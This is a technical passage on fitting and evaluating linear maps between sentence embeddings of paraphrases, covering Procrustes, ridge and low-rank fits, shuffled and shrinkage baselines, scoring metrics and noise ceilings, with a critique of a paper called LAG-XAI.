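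In the Twitter corpora, the order of the sentences in each pair is probably not neutral. Xu and colleagues ranked each topic's sentences by how common their words were within the topic, then drew the originals from the top 10% and the candidates from the top 50%, so the originals should be more typical of the topic. The file description, SemEval's *PIT 2015* (2014), lists two sentence columns without stating which one contains the original. In the Twitter URL Corpus, the originals are news headlines and the candidates include users' rewordings, so a shift from first to second could be a shift from edited to casual English. In PAWS, Zhang and colleagues swapped the sentences at random to hide which one they had generated.

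After random flipping, the mean displacement vector is small but not exactly zero. For 4,000 pairs with an average cosine of 0.75, a typical displacement has length 0.71 and the mean vector has length about 0.011, so a fitted translation of that size is noise.

Pairs with a known before and after should keep their order, and all other pairs should appear in both orders. Entering a plain-to-polite rewrite in both orders would cancel the shift from plain to polite along with the artefacts, and it would also hide rotations. If a rewrite turned every embedding in a plane by 40 degrees, and the embeddings were spread evenly around the origin, half the entries would turn by +40 degrees and half by −40. The best-fitting matrix would then be cos 40° ≈ 0.77 times the identity, so the rotation would look like shrinkage.

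### Splitting by topic and source

A full 768-by-768 matrix has about 590,000 free entries, and the PIT-2015 training set has 3,996 paraphrase pairs, so the matrix can learn a lot about individual topics. For example, it might move any tweet about the basketball player Stephen Curry towards the average tweet about him. This would work well on new tweets about Curry but fail on topics absent from the training data.

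The development set of PIT-2015 cannot detect this. According to SemEval's file description, the training and development pairs come from the same period and the same trending topics, and Xu and colleagues confirm that the split is random. *LAG-XAI* fits on the training set and tests on the development set, but wrongly describes the development topics as novel.

Each line of the file includes a topic number, so it is easy to make a better split by pooling the two sets and holding out whole topics in turn. The pooled set has 5,466 paraphrase pairs. The official test set comes from a later period, but it contains only 175 paraphrases on 20 topics, so it works better as a final check than as the main test.

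Shared source sentences make the same problem worse. If x appears with one paraphrase in training and another in testing, the map may already have memorised where to send x. The 13,063 training pairs in PIT-2015 probably come from only about 1,300 originals, since workers judged ten candidates for each. Confidence intervals that treat the pairs as independent will then be too narrow, so resampling whole topics is safer.

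The other corpora have better splits. Zhang and colleagues split the Wikipedia section of PAWS so that no source sentence appears in more than one part. Lan and colleagues collected their test tweets about seven weeks after the last training tweets, although a long-running news story could still appear in both sets.

### Hard negatives

A map can bring a sentence close to its paraphrase and equally close to a sentence that means something else. Unrelated sentences are too easy a test for this, so we need sentences that differ from the original by only a few words but mean something else. Li and colleagues produce such sentences, which they call foils, with a system called Sentence Smith. It parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule and generates a new sentence from it. The table illustrates the five rules and shows how often the encoders they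 tested placed the foil at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase.

| Edit | "The big tiger bites the snake" becomes | Foil at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | The small tiger bites the snake | 31% |
| Negation | The big tiger does not bite the snake | 29% |
| Role swap | The snake bites the big tiger | 21% |
| Omission | The big tiger bites | 10% |
| Broader term | The big tiger bites the animal | 9% |

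Two annotators checked 200 foils, and each found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Li and colleagues had kept only foils that a separate model classified as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence. This filter makes the last two rows hard to interpret. Leaving out a detail or using a broader term usually gives a sentence that the original entails, so the foils in those rows are probably unusual.

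To test a map T on an original s, a paraphrase p and a foil f, we can write each for its embedding and count how often

‖T(s) − p‖ < ‖T(s) − f‖

and compare this with the count for the identity map on the same triples. If T reduces the distance to p but leaves the count unchanged, it hasn't made paraphrases any easier to tell from foils.

An improvement can still be misleading when the foil is made from the original sentence, as in the data of Li and colleagues. Such a foil keeps the original's wording, so a map could improve the result merely by moving the embedding away from that wording. Making the foil from the paraphrase prevents this. For example, the map must then send "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" closer to "The snake bites the tiger" than to "The tiger bites the snake", which uses the same words as the paraphrase.

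The annotators also found 34–45% of the generated foils less fluent than the sentences they came from, and a map might benefit from this difference in fluency. One control would be to pass the paraphrases through the same parser and generator without editing the graph.

### The encoder

If an encoder was trained on duplicate questions from Quora, as one of the SimCSE variants was, its training data may include many of the sentences in the Quora part of PAWS, which would make the identity map look unusually good. An encoder without any sentence-level training, such as averaged BERT vectors, is a useful comparison because it has not been trained to ignore wording.

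An experimenter should decide how to scale the embeddings before fitting the map. If their norms vary with sentence length, a map can reduce its squared error by predicting the norm, which cosine similarity ignores. *LAG-XAI* scales its embeddings to norm one and rescales the map's output before computing cosine similarity.

The embeddings may also lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *LAG-XAI* assumes this for Sentence-BERT, citing earlier work, but it is easy to measure. For embeddings of length one with mean μ, the average cosine between two sentences drawn at random is ‖μ‖². If this is 0.64, a map that ignores its input and always returns μ has an average cosine of ‖μ‖ = 0.8 with the correct paraphrase, and someone who reported only that average might think the map was successful.

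A study should report the average cosine similarity of unrelated sentences, and it should subtract the mean of the training embeddings before judging a fit. The average similarity depends on the text as well as the encoder. Embeddings of tweets about one basketball game will be closer together than those of tweets in general, even with an encoder that spreads sentences widely.

Encoders differ too much for one to represent the rest. Li and colleagues scored 29 encoders on how well they separate paraphrases from foils, where 1 is perfect. LaBSE came first on the PAWS items with 0.97 but scored only 0.54 on the ChatGPT items, where sentence-t5-large reached 0.80. Public rankings are a poor guide to these scores, since the encoders' order had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with their order on MTEB, a broad benchmark of embedding tasks.

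These differences affect the fitted map because the shrinkage map depends on how much of the variance in each direction comes from meaning and how much from wording, and both vary with the encoder. A matrix fitted on one encoder also can't be used with another, because the coordinates mean different things. A summary of the map might carry over, such as the share of variance it explains or the angle of a rotation, but finding out requires a new fit. *LAG-XAI* uses a single encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, and assumes that its geometric findings also hold for embeddings with more dimensions. Repeating the fit on a few encoders with different training would test that assumption with little extra work, since the pairs and the split can stay the same.

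## Fitting the map, from a fixed shift to a full matrix

Fitting a map means choosing a family of maps and finding the one that brings the embeddings of the original sentences closest to those of their paraphrases. The main families all have closed-form solutions, so fitting takes a few matrix operations and no iterative training.

Write xᵢ and x′ᵢ for the embeddings of the i-th original and its paraphrase, and μ and μ′ for the means of the two columns. Apart from these means, the solutions use only two matrices:

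S = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − μ′)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

S is the covariance of the originals. C is the cross-covariance, which measures how the paraphrases' coordinates vary with the originals'. Fitting means choosing the map T in the family that minimises the mean of ‖x′ᵢ − T(xᵢ)‖².

Four made-up pairs in two dimensions will serve as an example (we don't scale these vectors to length one):

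- (3, 0) becomes (3.8, 1.6)
- (2, 1) becomes (2.7, 1.4)
- (1, 0) becomes (2.2, 0.4)
- (2, −1) becomes (3.3, 0.6)

The means are μ = (2, 0) and μ′ = (3, 1). The identity map has a mean squared error of 2.425.

### Translation

The best translation adds the mean difference, t = μ′ − μ. It has 768 parameters, one per dimension, and leaves the differences between sentence embeddings unchanged. In the example, t = (1, 1), and the error falls to 0.425.

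### Orthogonal maps

Finding the best orthogonal map Q is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since Q preserves lengths, ‖x′ − Qx‖² equals ‖x′‖² + ‖x‖² − 2x′·Qx, and only the last term depends on Q. The best Q therefore makes the average of x′·Qx as large as possible. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, give the standard solution, which Peter Schönemann published in 1966. It starts from the singular value decomposition of the cross-product matrix, which is C if we subtract the means first:

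C = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ

U and V are orthogonal, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values. The solution keeps the directions that C pairs up and discards how strongly it pairs them. An orthogonal matrix has one free angle for each pair of coordinate axes, so it has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 parameters.

In the example, an orthogonal map fits much better if we subtract the means first. The best orthogonal map about the origin is a 20-degree rotation, which mostly turns one mean towards the other. Its error is 1.545, worse than the translation's. If we subtract the means, rotate, and add μ′ back, the angle becomes 37 degrees and the error drops to 0.125.

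An orthogonal map must also specify a rotation in every direction, even where the pairs contain almost no information about it. Where the singular values of C are close to zero, the formula still returns a full-sized rotation, but sampling noise largely determines it. Noise can also determine whether Q includes a reflection. If it does, the best pure rotation has a mean squared error that is higher by four times the smallest singular value. With 768 singular values, the smallest may well be so close to zero that the choice is nearly random.

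Comparing dot products can test for an orthogonal map without fitting one. If paraphrasing rotated the embeddings about the origin, the dot product of any two originals would equal the dot product of their paraphrases. Maystre and colleagues prove conversely that if these dot products differ by δ (root mean square over all pairs of sentences), some orthogonal map has a mean squared error of at most √(2d) δ, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 768, the bound is about 39δ. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.75, δ would have to be below 0.013.

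### Affine maps

The least-squares affine map is

A = C S⁻¹, t = μ′ − Aμ

The matrix has 768² = 589,824 entries and the shift adds 768, for a total of 590,592 parameters.

In the example, A has the rows (0.8, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), so it halves the second coordinate and then rotates by 37 degrees. The error is zero because the pairs follow a map of this form exactly. The constant term, t = (1.4, −0.2), again differs from the average displacement, (1, 1), because t is where the map sends the origin, which may be far from any sentence embedding.

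| Map | Parameters in 768 dimensions | Error on the four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 2.425 |
| Translation | 768 | 0.425 |
| Orthogonal, about the origin | 294,528 | 1.545 |
| Orthogonal plus shift | 295,296 | 0.125 |
| Affine | 590,592 | 0 |

A perfect affine fit can be meaningless, because with 769 pairs or fewer, an affine map can normally reproduce every paraphrase exactly, even if the paraphrases are shuffled so that they no longer match their sentences. A map that fits more closely can also perform worse. When Maystre and colleagues aligned film embeddings from a recommender system retrained in successive months, the orthogonal map was better at finding similar films than the best unrestricted matrix. They suggest this is because the orthogonal map preserves the geometry of the embeddings.

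### When the covariance is nearly singular

The weak point of the affine formula is S⁻¹, because embeddings vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If v is a principal direction of the originals (an eigenvector of S) with variance s, then Av = Cv/s, so a small s magnifies any noise in Cv.

Suppose 4,000 pairs have a total variance of 1, and even the true affine map leaves a mean squared error of 0.5. If the variance is spread evenly over the 768 directions, the error in the estimate of Av, for a unit vector v, will typically have length 0.31. If the variance along v is a thousandth of that, the error will typically have length 9.8. This barely affects the predictions, because sentences vary little along v, but a rotation angle or stretch factor calculated from the matrix will be mostly noise.

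*LAG-XAI* reports that such covariance matrices often have condition numbers above 10¹⁵. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and because double-precision arithmetic has only about 16 digits, such a matrix is effectively singular. *LAG-XAI* attributes the problem to the narrow cone of Sentence-BERT embeddings. Repeated originals may also contribute, since the rank of S is at most the number of distinct originals minus one. Some of the roughly 1,300 originals in the PIT-2015 training set have no paraphrase, and if fewer than 769 have one, S is exactly singular.

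In that case infinitely many matrices fit the pairs equally well, and something other than the pairs has to choose between them.

### Ridge penalties and their targets

The usual remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds λ‖A − B‖² to the error, where B is a target matrix and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is

A = (C + λB)(S + λI)⁻¹

van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, give this formula for a single output, and it carries over to embeddings one coordinate at a time. They also explain it through a change of variable. Writing A = B + D turns the problem into an ordinary ridge regression, with a target of zero, that predicts what B gets wrong. When B is the identity, that is the displacement x′ − x.

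How much the target matters depends on the direction. If A₀ is the unpenalised solution and v is again a principal direction with variance s, then

Av = [s/(s + λ)] A₀v + [λ/(s + λ)] Bv

The fitted map is a weighted average of the map fitted to the data alone and the target map. Where s is much smaller than λ, the target gets nearly all the weight.

| Target B | Effect on a direction with no variance | Limit under a heavy penalty |
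|---|---|---|
| Zero | Deletes it | Predicts the mean paraphrase μ′ every time |
| Identity | Leaves it alone | Translation by μ′ − μ |
| Orthogonal Q | Turns it as Q does | Q plus a shift |

Depending on the target, the same pairs can therefore make paraphrasing appear to delete information, change nothing or rotate everything. The intercept also changes automatically when a penalty shrinks the slopes, as *Nonparametric Generalized Ridge Regression* (2023) notes, so that the fit pivots about the mean.

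*Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) points out that even a wrong target can reduce the overall error if λ is well chosen, although the bias is smaller when the target is closer to the truth. For paraphrases, the identity seems the most sensible default because the encoder is trained toward it and because any departure from it in the fitted map must then come from the pairs.

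A penalty towards an orthogonal map needs more care. For B = Q, we can rewrite the solution as

A = Q + (C − QS)(S + λI)⁻¹

The second term is at most ‖C − QS‖/λ in size, so as λ grows it vanishes and A approaches Q, regardless of the pairs. In the two-dimensional example, where s = 0.5 in every direction, the true map halves one coordinate. The fitted map multiplies that coordinate by 0.95 when λ = 4.5 and by 0.995 when λ = 49.5. Someone who saw only the second fit would conclude that the rewrite preserves distances almost perfectly.

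*LAG-XAI* uses this kind of penalty, with the Procrustes solution as the target. Its formula sums over pairs instead of averaging, so λ is weighed against N times the variance. For the 3,996 training paraphrases in PIT-2015, with embeddings of length one, the summed variance is at most 3,996, or an average of 5.2 per direction. The reported penalties run from 100 to 5,000, so the data's average weight across directions is at most 5% when λ is 100 and 0.1% when λ is 5,000.

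The published results match the algebra. *LAG-XAI* measures deformation as the average distance of A's singular values from 1, which is zero for an orthogonal map. Deformation is 0.01005 at a penalty of 100, 0.00121 at 1,000 and 0.00025 at 5,000. Between the last two settings, the penalty rises by a factor of five and deformation falls by nearly the same factor. A penalty this heavy would produce low deformation for nearly any set of pairs, though *LAG-XAI* interprets it as evidence that paraphrasing preserves local distances.

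### Displacements on the sphere

None of these maps except a pure orthogonal one keeps embeddings of length one on the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, propose a method called RISE that does. It replaces subtraction and addition with two operations along great circles. The logarithm map gives the displacement from n to v as a vector tangent to the sphere at n, and the exponential map follows such a vector ξ back onto the sphere:

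log_n(v) = θ (v − cos θ n) / ‖v − cos θ n‖, where cos θ = n·v

exp_n(ξ) = cos‖ξ‖ n + sin‖ξ‖ ξ/‖ξ‖

Take n = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 0.8, so θ is 0.64 radians, or 37 degrees, and the logarithm is (0, 0.64, 0). The exponential map gives 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1, 0), which is v again.

We can't average such displacements directly over sentences, because each is tangent to the sphere at a different point. For example, at the sentence (0, 1, 0), the vector (0, 0.64, 0) points straight out of the sphere. Freenor and Alvarez therefore choose an orthogonal matrix R(n) for each n that takes n to a fixed reference direction e₁. They average the vectors R(n) log_n(v) to get a prototype p, and predict the rewrite of a new sentence n as exp_n(R(n)ᵀp).

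Many orthogonal matrices map n to e₁, and the choice affects the prediction. Freenor and Alvarez list two, a mirror reflection and a rotation in the plane of n and e₁. With e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and p = (0, 0.64, 0), the rotation sends the sentence (0, 1, 0) to (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the reflection sends it to (0.6, 0.8, 0). This example is extreme because the two matrices differ only within the plane of n and e₁, and in 768 dimensions p usually has a small component there.

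Despite the "rotation" in its title, the method is closer to a translation than to a Procrustes fit. It learns only p, which has 767 free coordinates. For a sentence perpendicular to p, both choices of R(n) give

cos‖p‖ n + sin‖p‖ p/‖p‖

If a sentence's embedding is perpendicular to p and the angle ‖p‖ is below 90 degrees, RISE gives the same result as adding a fixed vector of length tan‖p‖ in the direction of p and then rescaling to length one. The two methods differ when the embedding points partly along p or against it.

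### Low rank: of A or of A − I?

Maps of limited rank fall between a translation and a full matrix. A d × d matrix of rank k has k(2d − k) parameters, so for d = 768, a rank-10 matrix plus a shift has 15,260 + 768 = 16,028 parameters, about 3% of the full affine map. "Low rank" can describe either A itself, which then maps most directions to zero, or the change A − I, in which case A leaves most directions unchanged.

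If A has rank 10, its output depends on only ten numbers computed from the sentence, so two sentences whose embeddings differ only along the other 758 dimensions get the same prediction. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) treats such maps as compression. It aligns the embeddings of different image models and lowers the number of components the map keeps to test how much task-relevant content survives. This restriction is wrong for a paraphrase, which should keep the whole meaning.

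If A − I has rank 10, the map takes x to x plus a correction that lies in a ten-dimensional subspace, and everything outside this subspace stays as it was. This fits the idea of a simple rewrite, such as one that changes the politeness and length of a sentence but not its subject matter. A translation is the extreme case, with A − I = 0. A rotation by θ in one plane has rank 2, as the formula in Whitaker and colleagues shows. For perpendicular unit vectors u and w it is

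A = I + sin θ (wuᵀ − uwᵀ) + (cos θ − 1)(uuᵀ + wwᵀ)

The matrix A itself has full rank here, so somebody who limited A to rank 10 could never find this rotation.

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) uses both ideas to convert a new encoder's embeddings into an old encoder's. One adapter is UVᵀx + t, where U and V have 32 or 64 columns. The other adds a correction from a small neural network to x. Without the network's non-linear step, this second adapter would be the identity plus a matrix of rank at most 256, followed by a shift.

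Both restrictions have a closed-form solution. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, prove that three published formulas for the best rank-k matrix are equivalent. After subtracting the means, one of them amounts to fitting the unrestricted A₀ and projecting its predictions onto their k main directions:

A = P A₀, where P projects onto the k leading eigenvectors of C S⁻¹ Cᵀ

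To restrict A − I instead, we fit the displacements x′ − x in the same way. This gives A = I + P(A₀ − I), where P now projects onto the main directions of the predicted displacements. If S is singular, we use a pseudo-inverse in place of S⁻¹.

These formulas are sensitive to numerical precision. In one test by Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven with rank-deficient inputs, the three formulas had errors of 0.04, 5.6 and 32 in single precision on a graphics processor, but all three had an error of 0.038 in double precision. Encoders often output single-precision numbers, so it is safer to convert them to double precision before fitting.

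The rank of A − I is still not a perfect measure of simplicity. A map that shrinks every embedding by 10% has A − I = −0.1 I, which has full rank although one number describes it. A low rank also doesn't prove that an operation turned one sentence into the other. The shrinkage map arises when the two sentences word the same meaning independently. For this map, A − I equals −S_u(S_m + S_u)⁻¹, where S_m and S_u are the covariances of meaning and wording. Its rank is the number of dimensions along which wording varies, so if there are ten of these, A − I has rank 10.

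## Baselines that decide whether the fit means anything

Least squares returns a map for any list of sentence pairs, even if the paired sentences are unrelated. The fit is informative only when we compare it with simpler explanations of the same score. The checks below start with those that take the least work, so a claim that fails an early one needs no further testing.

### Scores on the training pairs

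If we fit an unregularised affine map in 768 dimensions to 4,000 pairs of unrelated sentences, it will explain about 19% of the variance on those same pairs by chance. After we subtract the mean, the 4,000 values of any one coordinate of the second sentences' embeddings form a vector in a space of 3,999 dimensions. The fit reproduces the part of this vector in the 768-dimensional subspace spanned by the coordinates of the first sentences' embeddings. A randomly oriented vector has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in every dimension, so this part accounts for 768/3,999 ≈ 0.19 of the total.

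A map fitted to 1,000 unrelated pairs explains 77% of the variance in those pairs by chance, and one fitted to 40,000 explains 2%. On new unrelated pairs, a map fitted to 4,000 pairs does worse than predicting the mean, with an explained variance of about −24% if the embeddings are roughly Gaussian. All the scores below are therefore for held-out pairs, preferably from held-out topics.

### The identity

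The identity baseline predicts that the paraphrase has the same embedding as the original. It needs no fitting, and the encoder's training makes it strong. If paraphrases have an average cosine of 0.75 with their originals, a fitted map whose predictions also average 0.75 with the paraphrases has not improved on this baseline.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain why the identity is so hard to beat in the word-analogy test. Let o_a be the displacement of one word pair, and let b, b* and o_b be the start word, end word and displacement of another. For vectors of length one, b + o_a has a higher cosine with b* than with b only if

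o_a·o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side equals half of ‖o_b‖², so two displacements of equal length must be within 60 degrees of each other. In the 40 relations that Fournier and colleagues examined, displacements tended to point the same way, but generally not closely enough to meet this condition.

Averaging many displacements makes the test easier to pass. If all displacements have the same length and an average cosine of 0.2 with one another, adding a single pair's displacement to another sentence gives 1.6 times the squared error of the identity baseline on average, while adding the mean of many displacements gives 0.8 times. A rewrite can therefore fail the analogy test, which uses a single pair, even if it involves a real shift.

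### The shrinkage map

A map that beats the identity may only be shrinking embeddings towards their mean, which improves the fit even if the two sentences are independent wordings of one meaning. The simplest shrinkage baseline multiplies all deviations from the mean by one factor, and a better one uses a separate factor for each principal direction.

The strictest baseline uses undirected paraphrases. To test a plain-to-polite map, we can pair plain requests with plain paraphrases, include each pair in both orders, and fit an affine map. This map shows how much shrinkage comes from rewording alone. We then add the mean displacement from plain to polite. If the combined map predicts polite requests as well as the full plain-to-polite fit does, we have no evidence that making a request polite does more than shift its embedding.

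For undirected pairs, the affine fit cannot beat this baseline because the two are the same map. When every pair appears in both orders, the cross-covariance C is symmetric, and the eigenvalues of A = CS⁻¹ are real and lie between −1 and 1. Only a clearly negative eigenvalue would conflict with the shrinkage model. It would mean that the two sentences of a pair tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean in some direction, for example because every pair contains one formal and one casual sentence. Checking for negative eigenvalues can therefore uncover a directed rewrite in a dataset that doesn't mark one.

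### Randomly re-paired sentences

The next check shuffles the paraphrases among the original sentences and repeats the whole fit. The control map should be fitted under the same conditions as the real one. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for instance, gives its control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones and repeats the shuffling ten times. If none of 99 shuffles scores as well as the true pairs, the p-value is 1/100.

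Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested an additive model of sentence embeddings in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 dialogue sentences, each labelled with the concepts it mentions, such as a location or a genre. They fitted one vector per concept, then added the vectors to predict the average embedding of an unseen combination of concepts. With a small Sentence-BERT model, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings was 0.776, versus 0.487 when they shuffled the labels. The right combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time, versus 4% with shuffled labels.

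This check rules out scores that come only from the number of parameters or the region where the embeddings lie. But even the identity map passes it, because paraphrases are closer to their own originals than to other sentences.

Shuffling only within topics makes a stricter test, because a map that sends every sentence to the centre of its topic will score as well on the shuffled pairs as on the true ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that separate successful from failed internal states of a language model. It shuffles the labels only among states from the same position in the model's reasoning, so a control probe can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 real probes in its main results beat their controls.

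Controls of this kind go back to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

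| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The network's 97.3 is weaker evidence about the word vectors than the linear probe's 97.2, because the network could have achieved much of it by memorising. Low selectivity means that we cannot tell whether it did, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Limiting the rank to 10 reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, which is a reason to try low-rank maps on paraphrases.

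Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in training and testing. Sentences rarely occur in both, but topics can if the split allows it. The equivalent control would randomly match each topic with another and pair every sentence with a paraphrase from the matched topic. A map that can learn this pairing and apply it to new sentences has enough capacity to memorise topics.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the control task does not resemble language. In the control task, it argues, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. The control score depends on the encoder as well as the probe, so we need to rerun the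 control for every encoder.

Shuffling can also show how much of a map's score comes from a penalty. We can fit a map to shuffled pairs and test it on true ones. If the penalty pulls the matrix towards the identity, this map may score well even though all its training pairs were wrong.

### Non-linear predictors

An affine map that passes these checks may still be a rough approximation to a curved one. Testing this requires training non-linear predictors on the same pairs. Lee and colleagues make this point about the linear representation hypothesis in general, arguing that studies that assume linearity without exploring alternatives can't rule out stronger results from a non-linear method.

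With only a few thousand pairs, a non-linear predictor can easily lose for reasons unrelated to linearity. A neural network that computes 768 output coordinates from scratch must first learn to copy its input, for example. It is better to choose predictors that fall back on a simple map when the pairs contain too little information:

- A small neural network with a skip connection computes Ax + t + g(x), where A and t come from the affine fit and g is a network with one hidden layer. If g starts at zero, training starts from the affine map.
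- Kernel regression computes x + Σᵢ wᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The kernel k falls from 1 towards 0 as x gets further from the training sentence xᵢ, and the vectors wᵢ come from a ridge regression on the displacements. A heavy penalty gives the identity.
- Nearest neighbours adds the average displacement of the k training sentences closest to x. If k includes all of them, this is the translation.
- A piecewise-affine map divides the embeddings into clusters and fits a separate affine map in each, with a penalty towards the global one. Five clusters of 4,000 pairs have about 800 pairs each, barely more than the 769 that an affine map can fit perfectly, so the penalty is essential.

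All predictors, including the affine map, should use the same training topics and the same validation topics for tuning. An unregularised affine map will probably do worse than a well-tuned kernel regression even if the true map is affine, and a carelessly trained network may do worse than a well-tuned affine map even if the true map is curved. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.525 and a linear probe scored 0.560. A wide enough network can compute anything a linear probe can, so the network's lower score is more likely due to the difficulty of training it than to an advantage of linearity.

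A non-linear predictor can outperform an affine one even when the rewrite itself is affine. When two sentences are independent wordings of one meaning, the best predictor is exactly linear only in special cases, such as when meanings and wordings are both Gaussian. If the embeddings form tight clusters, the best predictor moves each sentence towards the centre of its cluster, which a single affine map can only approximate. Fitting the same non-linear predictor to undirected paraphrases shows how much of its advantage comes from this effect.

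### Four ways to score a prediction

The choice of score can reverse the result of a comparison. *Cosine to the target*, the average cosine between T(x) and x′, is the least informative because it can be high even when the map has learned nothing. Guo and colleagues also tested a BERT network before any training. The predicted embeddings had an average cosine of 0.9884 with the true ones, compared with 0.9882 for shuffled labels, and they conclude that the embeddings do not capture the concepts. But the right combination was among the five nearest 44% of the time, compared with about 6% for five random guesses among the 90 combinations. The untrained network probably preserved some information about which words each sentence contained, which the cosines did not show.

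*Explained displacement* measures how much of the movement from x to x′ a map accounts for:

D(T) = 1 − Σ‖x′ − T(x)‖² / Σ‖x′ − x‖²

The identity map scores zero by construction, so a high cosine between paraphrases cannot inflate the score, but shrinkage can. If a share r of the variance in every direction comes from meaning and the rest from wording, the shrinkage map explains (1 − r)/2 of the displacement. That is 15% for r = 0.7 and 50% for unrelated sentences (r = 0), so worse paraphrases produce a higher score. A fitted map therefore has to beat the shrinkage baseline, not just score above zero.

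The sums in D(T) run over all coordinates at once. Some software instead computes explained variance for each coordinate and averages the results, but rotating the embeddings changes this average. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a quantity that changes when only the description changes is a property of the coordinates, not of the model.

*Retrieval* measures how often the right paraphrase is the candidate closest to T(x). The score depends on the number of candidates and how similar they are, so a study should report both. Distractors from the same topic make the test harder. The candidates must not include the original sentence, because it would always be the closest match under the identity map, which would then score zero.

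*ROC-AUC* measures how well a map separates paraphrases from other pairs. We compute the error ‖x′ − T(x)‖ for every pair and treat a low error as a sign of paraphrase. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair has a lower error than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair, counting ties as half. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every cutoff. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

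Suppose three paraphrase pairs have squared errors of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.97, and two non-paraphrase pairs have 0.95 and 1.10. The paraphrase pair has the lower error in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. But if the total variance is 1, the map explains only 7% of the paraphrases' variance, so it predicts the vectors poorly even though it ranks the pairs well.

A map that predicts better can have a lower AUC. In the one-dimensional example with r = 0.7, replacing the identity with the shrinkage map raises the explained variance from 0.40 to 0.49. If the values are Gaussian and the non-paraphrases are unrelated sentences, the AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.66, because shrinkage also brings the predictions closer to unrelated sentences.

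For embeddings of length one, the identity map's AUC is the AUC of cosine similarity. *LAG-XAI* reports 0.7713 for its affine map and 0.8405 for plain cosine, so applying the map made the pairs harder to separate.

AUC is more useful for testing a translation, because re-pairing changes neither mean and so leaves the fitted shift μ′ − μ exactly the same. Fournier and colleagues compute the cosines between the displacements of true pairs, do the same for shuffled pairs, and use AUC to measure how well the two sets of cosines separate. If countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, all displacements from a country to a capital will be roughly parallel, including the one from France to Beijing. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the displacements of true pairs are no more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. The same could happen with plain and polite requests.

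### The noise ceiling

Because a sentence has many paraphrases, even the best predictor makes some error. Predicting the average embedding of all the sentence's paraphrases gives the lowest possible squared error, and the score of this predictor is the noise ceiling.

To estimate it, we need at least two paraphrases of each sentence. If a sentence has K paraphrases with embeddings x′₁ to x′_K and average x̄′, their scatter is

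W = 1/(K − 1) Σₖ ‖x′ₖ − x̄′‖²

The ceiling on explained variance is 1 − W/V, where W is the variance among paraphrases of the same sentence, averaged over sentences, and V is the total variance of the paraphrases' embeddings. With two paraphrases per sentence, W is half their average squared distance. If that distance averages 0.6 and V = 1, then W = 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.70. PIT-2015 has about three training paraphrases per original, which makes it possible to estimate this ceiling.

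The other scores have ceilings too. If paraphrases of the same sentence have an average cosine of 0.75 with one another, a single prediction per sentence can have an average cosine of at most √0.75 ≈ 0.87 with them. In undirected pairs, the original is another paraphrase, so the average of ‖x′ − x‖² is 2W. The best predictor has a mean squared error of W, so it can explain at most half of the mean squared displacement.

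The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample of paraphrases. A language model that writes five versions in one go may reword the sentence in only a few ways, which makes the scatter too small and the ceiling too high for paraphrases by other writers.

Falling short of the ceiling is also not evidence of non-linearity, because the ideal predictor is given the sentence's meaning, while a real one is given an embedding that mixes meaning with wording. In the example with r = 0.7, the ceiling is 0.70 but the shrinkage map reaches only 0.49, and if everything is Gaussian, no other predictor based on x can do better. The gap counts against the affine map only if a non-linear predictor closes part of it.

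### From scores to a verdict

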